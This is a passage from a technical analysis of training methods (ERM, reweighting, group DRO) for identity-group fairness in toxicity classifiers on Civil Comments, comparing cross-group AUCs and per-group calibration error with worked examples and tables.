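| CelebA, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
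| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

These are accuracies on test data. Under standard training, both CelebA models classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, yet got most of the blond men in the test set wrong. A strong penalty prevented the networks from fitting every training photograph. With it, ERM's worst-group training accuracy was 40.4%, for blond men, while group DRO's was 93.4%. The penalty therefore helped only when combined with group DRO, and made ERM slightly worse.

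For BERT on MultiNLI, stopping after three epochs helped, but the penalty did not. Surana trained DistilBERT for a similarly short time, two epochs, so overtraining is not an obvious explanation for any poor results in that work.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* gives a partial theoretical explanation for the failure under standard training, since its proofs cover weights that change during training as well as fixed ones. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* proposes a loss that can still trade off performance between groups when the network fits all its training data.

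Even with a strong penalty, accuracy for small groups is lower on new data than on training data. The group DRO model of the bird photographs was 15.4 points less accurate on test data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, a group of 280 comments would have 0.12 added to its loss and a group of 134,000 only 0.005, so the small group would gain weight sooner. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on the bird photographs, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If C is too large, performance improves in the small groups but declines in the large ones. The same term would have no effect under ERM, because it would only add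 a constant to the average loss.

Sagawa and colleagues then compared group DRO with upweighting, in which they sampled every group equally often and minimised the ordinary loss. They tuned all the methods for worst-group accuracy on validation data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for upweighting and 88.9% for group DRO, so upweighting alone achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI, the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%. Upweighting scored lower than ERM on MultiNLI, but by no more than the standard error of 1.6 points. Group DRO's 13-point advantage over upweighting is much harder to attribute to chance. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting emphasised the rare group too much, at the expense of the others. Idrissi and colleagues later found simple balancing competitive with group DRO, so the MultiNLI result may not be typical.

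Group DRO also helped when the groups were imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. This is encouraging for comment data, where identity labels are incomplete and a comment may concern several identities.

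### What the objective leaves open

A model can have a low worst-group loss even if its scores don't match the real toxicity rates. For example, if the wording of some background comments gives no evidence either way and 8% of them are toxic, ERM would score them all 0.08, with a loss of 2.53 on the toxic ones and 0.08 on the harmless ones. Group DRO treats the toxic and harmless comments as separate groups and minimises the larger of the two losses. It would score them all 0.5, which makes both losses equal at 0.69. The score would still be 0.5 if 28.4% of the comments were toxic, because the toxicity rate does not affect either group's average loss.

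The miscalibration in this example comes from defining the groups partly by the toxicity label. If a developer grouped comments by identity alone, predicting the true probabilities would minimise every group's loss, and therefore the largest loss. But training on such groups would do less to stop the network from using an identity word as evidence of toxicity, because using that evidence lowers the average loss within each identity.

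The convex result applies to a network flexible enough to score every wording separately, so its ideal group DRO score is a reweighted score. For each identity, group DRO shifts the logit by as much as Surana's uncapped weights would, plus log(q₁/q₀), where q₁ and q₀ are the final weights of that identity's toxic and harmless groups. If the toxic background group ends up with three times the weight of the harmless one, a background comment with a true probability of 0.08 would score 0.75, compared with 0.50 under reweighting.

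Group losses below the maximum also have no effect on the objective. If the worst group's loss stays at 0.60, the objective has the same value whether the background loss is 0.10 or 0.55.

A classifier trained for its worst group may also fail to express uncertainty reliably for that group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested this on bird and celebrity photographs with classifiers that return a set of labels, meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of those in the worst group. With one confidence threshold for everyone, the worst group's rate varied by up to 36 percentage points between training methods, which included a version of group DRO applied only to the network's last layer. With a separate threshold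 for each group, it varied by at most 2.4 points. This rate is a different property from having accurate probabilities, but it too depended on more than the training objective.

### The weights in Surana's run

Surana updated the group weights after every batch, using the same exponential rule. The weights were unstable at η = 0.01, so Surana reduced η to 0.001, but the background still had 83% of the group weight. That is not far below its share of the data, about 91% in the test set. If there were 20 training groups, reweighting would give the two background groups a combined 10%. By this measure, the run was much closer to ERM than to reweighting.

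The likely cause of the weights Surana observed is how often each group appeared in a batch. The original algorithm draws every group equally often, but Surana suggests oversampling rare identities as a future remedy, which implies that the batches followed the proportions in the data. Two epochs in batches of 16 give 20,000 updates. If the training comments resemble the whole dataset, about 70% of the batches contained a toxic background comment, and only 7% contained a harmless comment about gay people. Suppose the two groups were equally hard, with an average loss of 0.35, and a group's weight changed only when it appeared. At η = 0.001, the toxic background group's weight would grow 134-fold before renormalisation and the other group's only 1.6-fold. With 20 groups, this would give the background roughly 80% to 90% of the weight. At η = 0.01, it would have nearly all the weight. The loss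 of 0.35 is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it, but frequency alone could produce the observed weights.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this problem frequency bias in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They trained language models on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty, and point out that if each group's weight follows its cumulative loss, common groups dominate even when they are easy. They instead base each weight on a running average of the group's mean loss. In plots from *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), the weights do change as developers hope, gradually rising for minority groups and falling for majority groups.

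Another possibility is that toxic background comments really were the hardest group. Because toxicity is rare, even a calibrated classifier has a much higher average loss on toxic comments than on harmless ones. Mentioning an identity tends to raise a comment's score, which helps with toxic comments about that identity but not with toxic comments that mention none. If so, group DRO was working as designed, but it was prioritising a group that few people had in mind when they worried about unfairness to Muslims or gay people. A heavy weight on toxic background comments would push scores up in general, and the average score of harmless comments about white people did rise, from 0.21 under ERM to 0.25 under group DRO. Surana does not report each group's loss or how the 83% was divided between toxic and harmless background comments, so it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

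The run is therefore a weak test of the group DRO objective. It used one model, one value of η and, most likely, batches that kept the groups in their natural proportions. A developer who copied this setup might well get similar scores, but sampling the groups equally often could change them considerably.

### Later work on stability

Balanced batches may matter more than the worst-group loss. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, separated their effects in a DistilBERT filter for toxic image prompts, with 12 groups formed from six varieties of English and two toxicity labels. When 99.5% of the training prompts were in Standard American English, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for ERM, 90.8% for ERM with balanced batches and 91.5% for group DRO, which also used balanced batches. The standard deviations across ten random starts were 17 to 20 points, so even the gain from balancing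 is uncertain. When the imbalance was milder, all three methods were almost perfect.

Balanced batches would not help with a group whose loss stays high for reasons that training cannot fix. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in speech recognition, where longer recordings tend to have higher losses. Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because it had many long recordings, although Spanish was among the languages the system recognised best. Such a group can eventually end up with all the weight. Bartelds and colleagues divided each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant, which slows the growth of weights that are already large. Together with batches matched by length, this reduced the error rate of the worst language in all five sets of languages they tested, by up to 47.1%.

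Toxicity labels could cause the same problem, because no classifier can reliably predict the label of a comment that split its raters almost evenly. A training group with many such comments would keep a high loss, and so keep gaining weight, however well the network had learned to score them.

Group DRO can also react too strongly to chance. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) note that the standard weight updates are noisy when batches contain few examples of some groups, and that they don't account for how hard a group has been over time. When they trained Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse than ordinary fine-tuning, by an average of 1.9 points for the main categories and 1.6 for the subcategories. Fodeh and colleagues' version smooths the losses over time and raises the weights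 of persistently hard groups without lowering the others. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four model sizes, though with only 448 training messages.

Tuning group DRO requires additional training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which η limits how far the weights may move from equality, and notes that a developer must train a separate model for each value of η they try.

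## How each training method orders comments across identity groups

The training objectives shift the scores of different groups by different amounts, which changes how comments from one group rank against comments from another. Researchers usually measure ordering with AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect order gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Small groups barely affect the AUC of a whole test set, so Borkan and colleagues divide the comments into four sets, by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a given identity, and compute AUC on three combinations of these sets.

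| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low value usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | The classifier separates toxic from harmless poorly within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Background | Mention the identity | Harmless comments about the identity score too high |
| BNSP AUC | Mention the identity | Background | Toxic comments about the identity score too low |

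BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means toxic. BNSP is the reverse.

### A worked example with eight comments

The table below gives invented scores for eight comments. The harmless comment about the fence, which scores 0.35, and the insult about printing the column, which scores 0.30, appeared earlier. The table's last column shows the scores after lowering the logits of all comments about gay people by 1.5, the shift relative to the background that reweighting would ideally produce.

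| Set | Scores | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Background, harmless | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| Background, toxic | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.90 |
| Mentions gay people, harmless | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.04, 0.11 |
| Mentions gay people, toxic | 0.25, 0.85 | 0.07, 0.56 |

To compute BPSN AUC, we compare each toxic background comment with each harmless comment about gay people, which gives four pairs. Before the shift, three pairs are in the right order. The fourth is not, because the insult scores below the fence comment, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. We compute the other measures in the same way.

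| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Overall AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

After the shift, the fence comment ranks below the insult, as it should. But the toxic comment about gay people that scored 0.25 now scores 0.07, below a harmless background comment at 0.20. Subgroup AUC stays the same because the shift doesn't change the order of comments within the group.

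Overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of groups, as Kallus and Zhou show in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019). The weight of each combination is its share of all toxic–harmless pairs. In the example, every weight is 1/4. In Civil Comments, the pairs used to compute BPSN AUC for gay people make up about 0.5% of the total, so overall AUC would drop by only about 0.005 if this measure fell from 1 to 0. The pairs used to compute BNSP AUC make up more, about 2.2%, because toxicity is more common in comments about gay people. A method that raises BPSN AUC by as much as it lowers BNSP AUC will therefore lower overall AUC.

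### Score shifts that the three AUCs miss

Borkan and colleagues simulated several kinds of bias to find out which measures detect them. They also proposed the average equality gap, which they calculate separately for toxic and harmless comments. It is the probability that a comment from the identity group scores higher than one with the same label from the background, minus 0.5. The gap ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, and zero is ideal.

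| Simulated bias in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Gap, toxic | Gap, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small upward shift | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Large upward shift | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Large downward shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Poor separation within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| Wider spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

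A small upward shift leaves all three AUCs near 1 because the group's harmless comments still score below toxic background comments. A carefully chosen threshold would work for everyone, but a slightly lower one would flag harmless comments from this group and hardly any from the background. If the group's scores are only more spread out, neither the AUCs nor the gaps show it. Borkan and colleagues also repeated the large upward shift with many more toxic than harmless comments in the group, and the values stayed the same, so a group's toxicity rate does not affect these measures directly.

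The small-shift problem also occurs in practice. Between the first and sixth versions of Perspective, BPSN AUC on artificial sentences containing "lesbian" rose from 0.67 to 0.98, but the gap for harmless sentences fell only from +0.47 to +0.41. In the sixth version, a harmless sentence with the word rarely scored higher than a toxic one, but it still scored higher than other harmless sentences in 91% of pairs.

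The average equality gap has the opposite weakness, since a classifier that scored comments at random would get a perfect score of zero. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, found that the two kinds of measure can lead to different conclusions about real classifiers. They trained BERT on Civil Comments using several ways of combining a few accurate labels with many noisy ones. The methods with the highest overall AUC also had the highest subgroup and BPSN AUCs. But under every method, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity scored higher than a harmless background comment in about 68% of pairs. The methods with higher AUCs may have been more accurate without being any less likely to raise the scores of comments about identities.

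### The Jigsaw competition score

Jigsaw used the three AUCs to score a public competition on Civil Comments in 2019. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw's slides on the website of Data Council. The score had four equally weighted parts, as *MAFIA* (2024) sets out:

score = 0.25 · (overall AUC + M(subgroup AUC) + M(BPSN AUC) + M(BNSP AUC))

Here M is a power mean over the N identities, M(m) = ((1/N) · Σ mₛ⁻⁵)^(−1/5), where mₛ is the AUC for identity s. The negative power gives low AUCs more influence. For two identities with AUCs of 0.5 and 1.0, M is 0.57, while the ordinary average is 0.75. A team therefore gained more by raising its lowest AUC than its highest.

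The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) recommends a combined score because it makes methods easier to compare. Borkan and colleagues warn, however, that any single number is likely to hide essential information. The competition score could stay the same while a classifier made fewer errors on harmless comments and more on toxic ones, as in the example with eight comments.

### Results for the three training methods

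Surana found such a trade-off. Overall AUC was 0.940 under ERM, 0.926 under reweighting and 0.928 under group DRO. The table shows the results by identity. A dash marks groups with too few toxic test comments to measure BNSP AUC.

| Comments that mention | Subgroup AUC, ERM | BPSN, ERM | BPSN, reweighted | BPSN, group DRO | BNSP, ERM | BNSP, reweighted | BNSP, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
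| White people | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Black people | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |
| Muslims | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 | – | – | – |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 | – | – | – |
| Jewish people | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
| Christians | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| Women | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.940 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
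| Men | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.914 |

Under ERM, BPSN AUC is lower than BNSP AUC in all four groups that have both. This pattern is expected when a classifier treats an identity as evidence of toxicity, although differences in toxicity rates alone can also produce it. Both fairness methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC for all four that Surana could measure. The bootstrap interval for each change excludes zero.

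Surana reports that subgroup AUC did not change, but gives figures only for ERM. If it did stay the same, the fairness methods moved the groups' scores relative to each other without getting better at telling toxic from harmless comments within a group. For comments about white people and comments about Black people, ERM put about a quarter of the toxic–harmless pairs within each group in the wrong order, and shifting a whole group's scores cannot correct any of them.

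Overall AUC fell, so the gains in BPSN AUC do not come from better general accuracy, as they may have in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues. The loss in BNSP AUC, partly offset by the gain in BPSN AUC, could explain the whole fall under reweighting. Suppose that 16% of the test comments mentioning an identity are toxic, as in the version of Civil Comments that pools eight identities. The pairs used to calculate BNSP AUC would then make up about 17% of all pairs in Surana's test set, and those used for BPSN AUC about 7%. An average BNSP loss of 0.11 and an average BPSN gain of 0.07 would lower overall AUC by about 0.014, the fall Surana observed. This rough estimate gives no reason to think that reweighting made the order of background comments worse.

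Reweighting seems to have done more than shift the scores, however. Kallus and Zhou give a formula for AUCs when the scores in each set follow a normal distribution. If the four sets also have the same spread, a pure shift that raised BPSN AUC for white people from 0.780 to 0.884 would lower BNSP AUC from 0.948 to 0.885, but Surana observed 0.830. The same calculation predicts a smaller loss than Surana found for every measurable group under both fairness methods. The simplest explanation is that both methods also made some cross-group comparisons less accurate, although the assumption of equal spread may be wrong.

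### Which method orders comments most fairly

Surana concludes that reweighting has the best ranking fairness because it has the highest BPSN AUC for seven of the eight identities. The conclusion changes if errors on toxic comments count too. Kallus and Zhou measure unfairness by the difference between the two cross-group AUCs, which here is BNSP minus BPSN. A positive difference means the classifier ranks harmless comments about the identity less accurately than toxic ones, and a negative difference means the reverse.

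| Comments that mention | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | +0.168 | −0.054 | −0.011 |
| Christians | +0.039 | −0.141 | −0.035 |
| Women | +0.074 | −0.088 | +0.034 |
| Men | +0.099 | −0.068 | +0.029 |

By this measure, reweighting overcorrected in all four groups, and for Christians and women it left a larger difference than ERM did. Group DRO left the smallest difference in every group. This advantage may not be specific to its objective, since this run stayed fairly close to ERM. Milder fixed weights might produce a similar balance.

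The competition score gives yet another ranking. For these four identities, and with subgroup AUC held constant, ERM would score highest, with group DRO about 0.006 lower and reweighting about 0.012 lower, even though Jigsaw designed the score to reward less biased classifiers. The preferred method therefore depends on how a site weighs wrongly flagged harmless comments against missed abuse.

These figures come from one training run per method. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (*Your fairness may vary*, 2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen language models, including DistilBERT, from several random starts. On the Jigsaw data, accuracy hardly changed between starts, but a measure of fairness at a fixed threshold varied by up to 0.05. They compared large groups, such as all comments that mention religion, so results for a single religion could vary more. AUC may be steadier than their measure. Even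 so, group DRO's BPSN gain of 0.012 for women could easily disappear in another run, while reweighting's gains of more than 0.10 for white people and for gay or lesbian people are harder to attribute to chance.

### Why error rates at a fixed threshold may not improve

BPSN AUC can rise without reducing the number of mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. In the example with eight comments, the classifier makes two mistakes before the shift, missing the toxic comments at 0.30 and 0.25, and makes the same two afterwards. The harmless comments were already below the threshold, so lowering their scores changed the ranking without changing any decisions.

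Reweighting had a similar effect in Surana's experiment. The average score of harmless comments about gay or lesbian people fell from 0.167 to 0.076, but most of them were probably already well below the 0.5 threshold. A few harmless comments rose above 0.99. The lower BNSP AUCs also suggest that more of the toxic comments about identities fell below the threshold, and these count as errors too.

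Group DRO improved the order while raising the scores of harmless comments. For comments about Muslims, the average harmless score rose from 0.147 to 0.198, yet BPSN AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.894, probably because the scores of toxic background comments rose even more. A site that kept its old threshold would not benefit from the improved order. For comments about white people, the error rate at a threshold of 0.5 exceeded the background's by 19.9 percentage points under ERM, 21.7 under reweighting and 20.5 under group DRO.

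### Cross-group ranking in other systems

Unequal ranking between groups also occurs when the AUCs within the groups are similar. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. AUC was 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But the model ranked a black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. Training with an algorithm that directly optimises overall AUC gave almost the same results.

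Kallus and Zhou nearly equalised the two figures, at 0.724 and 0.716, by applying an increasing function to one group's scores. Overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730, and the order within each group stayed the same. This supports the interpretation that Surana's results mainly reflect whole groups moving in the ranking.

Developers can also train directly for the order of comments across groups. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) maximises overall AUC while requiring every within-group and cross-group AUC to stay close to it. *FairPOT* (2025) instead balances overall AUC against the difference between the two cross-group AUCs. Both criteria would penalise the overcorrection in Surana's reweighted model, whereas training for a high BPSN AUC alone would not.

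Commercial classifiers also rank comments more accurately for some identity groups than for others. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024, using an older measure called pinned AUC. This measure mixes comments about one identity with an equal number of random comments and computes a single AUC, so it cannot show whether the harmless or the toxic comments are misranked. On Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC was 0.94 for women, 0.87 for Black people and 0.86 for LGBTQIA+ people. Its overall AUC was 0.972, but this is not fully comparable because the overall test included only comments on which all raters agreed.

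Language models do not necessarily rank comments better. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), the average of the three bias AUCs on Jigsaw data was 0.739 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.742 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.487 for Gemma-7B, all small models from 2024. The overall AUC inferred from the published scores is about 0.75 for Llama and Qwen, so their low bias AUCs mostly reflect weak toxicity detection in general. Surana's much smaller ERM model averages about 0.89 on the four identities with complete figures, although the two tests cover different identities.

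A low BPSN AUC on real comments does not prove that the identity itself raised the scores, because comments about one group may be harder to judge than comments about another. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) separated these explanations by giving four recent language models sentences that differed only in the identity named. In the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched sentences, the rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the other groups. Much of the difference in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which it included for only some groups.

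However, the model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. For example, it classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song measured error rates on short test sentences rather than AUCs on news comments. Still, a training method that lowers BNSP AUC for women could worsen this weakness in a classifier that already has it.

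## How far each method's scores can be trusted as probabilities in each group

AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks comments, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means the same probability of toxicity in every group. This consistency matters to any site that uses a fixed threshold.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far scores are from the observed toxicity rates. To compute it, we sort the comments into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its comments labelled toxic. ECE is the average of these differences, ignoring their sign and weighting each bin by its number of comments n_m:

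ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |toxicity rate in bin m − average score in bin m|

Surana uses 15 equal-width bins and computes a separate ECE for each identity group. The calibration gap is the group's ECE minus the background's, so a positive gap means the scores are less reliable for the group.

The invented example below has 1,000 comments and only two scores.

| Comments | Scored 0.05 | Of these, toxic | Scored 0.60 | Of these, toxic | ECE |
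|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 900 | 45 (5%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 |
| Mention gay people | 40 | 2 (5%) | 10 | 3 (30%) | 0.06 |
| All | 940 | 47 (5%) | 60 | 33 (55%) | 0.003 |

The background scores are exactly right. Among the comments about gay people, a fifth have scores that are 0.30 too high, which gives an ECE of 0.06. The overall ECE is only 0.003 because these comments make up a twentieth of the total.

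The overall ECE is never higher than the average of the groups' ECEs, weighted by group size, because pooling groups can make their calibration errors cancel but cannot add to them.

### Results for the three training methods

Surana found the same pattern under ERM. The overall ECE was 0.013, yet every identity group had a higher ECE than the background.

| | ERM | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
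| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Background ECE | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Gap, white people | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Gap, Black people | +0.085 | +0.230 | +0.027 |
| Gap, Muslims | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Gap, gay or lesbian people | +0.087 | +0.153 | −0.004 |
| Gap, Jewish people | +0.134 | +0.160 | +0.011 |
| Gap, Christians | +0.032 | +0.049 | −0.008 |
| Gap, women | +0.029 | +0.069 | +0.007 |
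| Gap, men | +0.033 | +0.085 | +0.010 |

Reweighting increased the gap for all eight groups and roughly tripled it for white and Black people. The bootstrap intervals exclude zero for every gap under ERM and reweighting, but include zero for every gap under group DRO.

Group DRO made calibration error similar across groups by raising it in the background, so a moderator who reads its scores as probabilities is misled about every group to a similar degree. Its background ECE was about 12 times ERM's, and its ECE was higher than ERM's in every group except Jewish people. The rise in harmless comments' scores suggests that its background scores are mostly too high. If so, they average about 0.20, although only about 8% of background comments are toxic.

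Two groups can have the same ECE and still be treated unequally, because ECE measures the size of errors but not their direction. If scores are 0.12 too high for comments about one group and 0.12 too low for comments about another, both groups have an ECE of 0.12. A site with a single threshold would then remove too many harmless comments about the first group and leave up too much abuse of the second.

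The overall ECEs for group DRO and reweighting are hard to reconcile with the group figures. The background makes up 91% of the test set, so an overall ECE of 0.134 under group DRO would require an average ECE of about 0.30 on the remaining comments, but the eight reported groups have ECEs between 0.10 and 0.15. The overall figure for reweighting is too high by a smaller margin. Surana may have computed the overall and group figures in slightly different ways. The comparisons below use only the group and background figures.

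### Reweighted scores do not follow the ideal shift

In the ideal case described earlier, reweighting raises the logits of background comments by 2.44 and those of comments about gay people by only 0.93. The scores for background comments should therefore become badly calibrated, but their measured ECE was only 0.025.

The size of the error can be calculated for ideal reweighted scores, which are correct probabilities for a set in which half the comments are toxic. The scores average 0.5 on such a set, so if harmless comments have an average score of a, toxic ones must average 1 − a. In a group with toxicity rate r, the average score is then (1 − r) · a + r · (1 − a), which exceeds r by a · (1 − 2r). When r is below one half, the shift raises every score, so this excess is also the ECE.

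The value of *a* depends on how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments. The estimates in the table use ERM's AUCs and assume that the logits of toxic and harmless comments follow normal distributions with equal spread. The toxicity rate for women comes from Borkan and colleagues, and the rate for the background is the overall 8%. The other rates are inferred from the percentages of harmless comments that Surana reports as high-scoring, since these percentages are possible only for certain total numbers of harmless comments.

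| Comments | Toxicity rate | Predicted ECE, ideal reweighting | Measured ECE, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 8% | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Mention women | 14% | 0.18 | 0.094 |
| Mention Muslims | 18% | 0.19 | 0.117 |
| Mention gay or lesbian people | 27% | 0.14 | 0.178 |
| Mention white people | 34% | 0.13 | 0.257 |

The background has the largest logit shift. Its predicted ECE is slightly below the largest because comments about women and Muslims are harder to classify. The measured errors are in nearly the opposite order, with the smallest in the background and the largest for comments about white people, where the formula predicts the smallest error.

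The direction of the errors doesn't match the ideal shift either. That shift makes every score too high, but most of the error for comments about white people comes from scores that are too low. About 183 of these 276 comments are harmless, with an average score of 0.129. Even if all the harmless comments should have scored zero, scores that are too high could contribute at most 0.09 to the ECE of 0.257, so scores that are too low must contribute at least 0.17. For comments about gay or lesbian people, scores that are too low contribute at least 0.12 of 0.178. The fall in BNSP AUC also suggests that the reweighted model scores abuse aimed at these groups too low.

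This may be largely because the reweighted model memorised heavily weighted comments, which was suggested earlier as a cause of its extreme scores, although Surana did not test this explanation. Under reweighting, 10.4% of harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9, compared with 0.5% under ERM, even though the average score for these comments fell. Extreme scores are especially damaging where the classifier is often wrong, and the two largest gaps are in the groups with the lowest subgroup AUCs, white and Black people. Background comments are numerous and have small weights, so the network has less opportunity to memorise each one.

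Clipping is a less likely explanation because it affects only training groups with fewer than about 160 comments. If the training set has the same proportions as the test set, it contains more than 700 toxic comments about white people. Clipping might have affected comments about Jewish people, but it cannot explain the largest gap.

### How much of the measured error is sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If ten comments each have a 25% chance of being toxic, the observed rate can be 20% or 30% but not 25%, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) calls this effect folding, because taking the absolute value folds negative errors onto the positive side.

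When a bin's true error is zero, its estimated absolute error still averages σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ, where σ is the standard error of the estimate. This upward bias is larger in small groups because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comments. The bias almost disappears when the true error is several times larger than σ, because few estimates then fall on the wrong side of zero.

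Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrate the effect with data on deaths after heart attacks, using a measure similar to ECE that has a smooth curve instead of bins. They tested the same models on random samples of different sizes. For a well-calibrated model, the average measured error was 0.0130 with 500 patients and 0.0044 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of about 0.0120 with 500 patients, so nearly all of the error in the small samples was noise.

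Surana compares groups of 83 to 566 comments with a background of 18,217. For the 83 comments about Jewish people, noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE above zero, by an amount that depends on how the scores are spread across the 15 bins. If each comment's true probability of toxicity is the midpoint of its bin, the ECE would average about 0.09 with 45, 11, 6, 4 and 3 comments in the five lowest bins, two in each of the next four and one in each of the top six. It would average about 0.05 with 75 comments in the lowest bin and the other eight in separate bins.

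The next table applies the first of these distributions to every group, scaling the noise by the square root of the group's size.

| Comments that mention | Number | ECE expected from noise alone | Measured ECE, ERM | Measured ECE, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.185 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.07 | 0.096 | 0.178 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.07 | 0.095 | 0.255 |
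| Muslims | 247 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.117 |
| White people | 276 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.257 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| Men | 506 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.110 |
| Women | 566 | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.094 |
| No identity | 18,217 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

For Christians, men and women, noise alone could produce almost all of the error measured under ERM. The noise estimates may be too high for these groups if most of their scores are close to zero, but they still cast doubt on Surana's conclusion that ERM is significantly miscalibrated on every group. The evidence of miscalibration is strongest for the white and Jewish groups, where the measured error exceeds the noise estimate by more than two standard deviations.

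Surana's bootstrap intervals do not solve the problem. Each resample adds noise to a test set that is already noisy, so its ECE tends to be even higher than the test set's. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that this shifts the whole interval upwards, and that an interval for the calibration error can never include zero, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. An interval for the gap between a group and the background can include zero, but it also shifts upwards when the group is much smaller than the background.

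The effect is visible in the intervals. ERM's gap for Black people is +0.085, close to the lower end of its interval (+0.077 to +0.180). Under reweighting, the gap is +0.230, and the interval (+0.168 to +0.306) is much more symmetrical around it. Folding should produce this difference, because the reweighted model's errors are large compared with the noise.

Comparing methods on the same group is more reliable than comparing a group with the background, because the comments and sample size stay the same. Reweighting raised the ECE in all eight groups, from an increase of 0.03 for Christians to 0.17 for white people. Its more extreme scores should also produce less noise than ERM's, since the variance p(1 − p) is small near 0 and 1. The conclusion that reweighting worsened calibration for the identity groups therefore still holds for this pair of models, although the increases could be larger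 or smaller in another training run.

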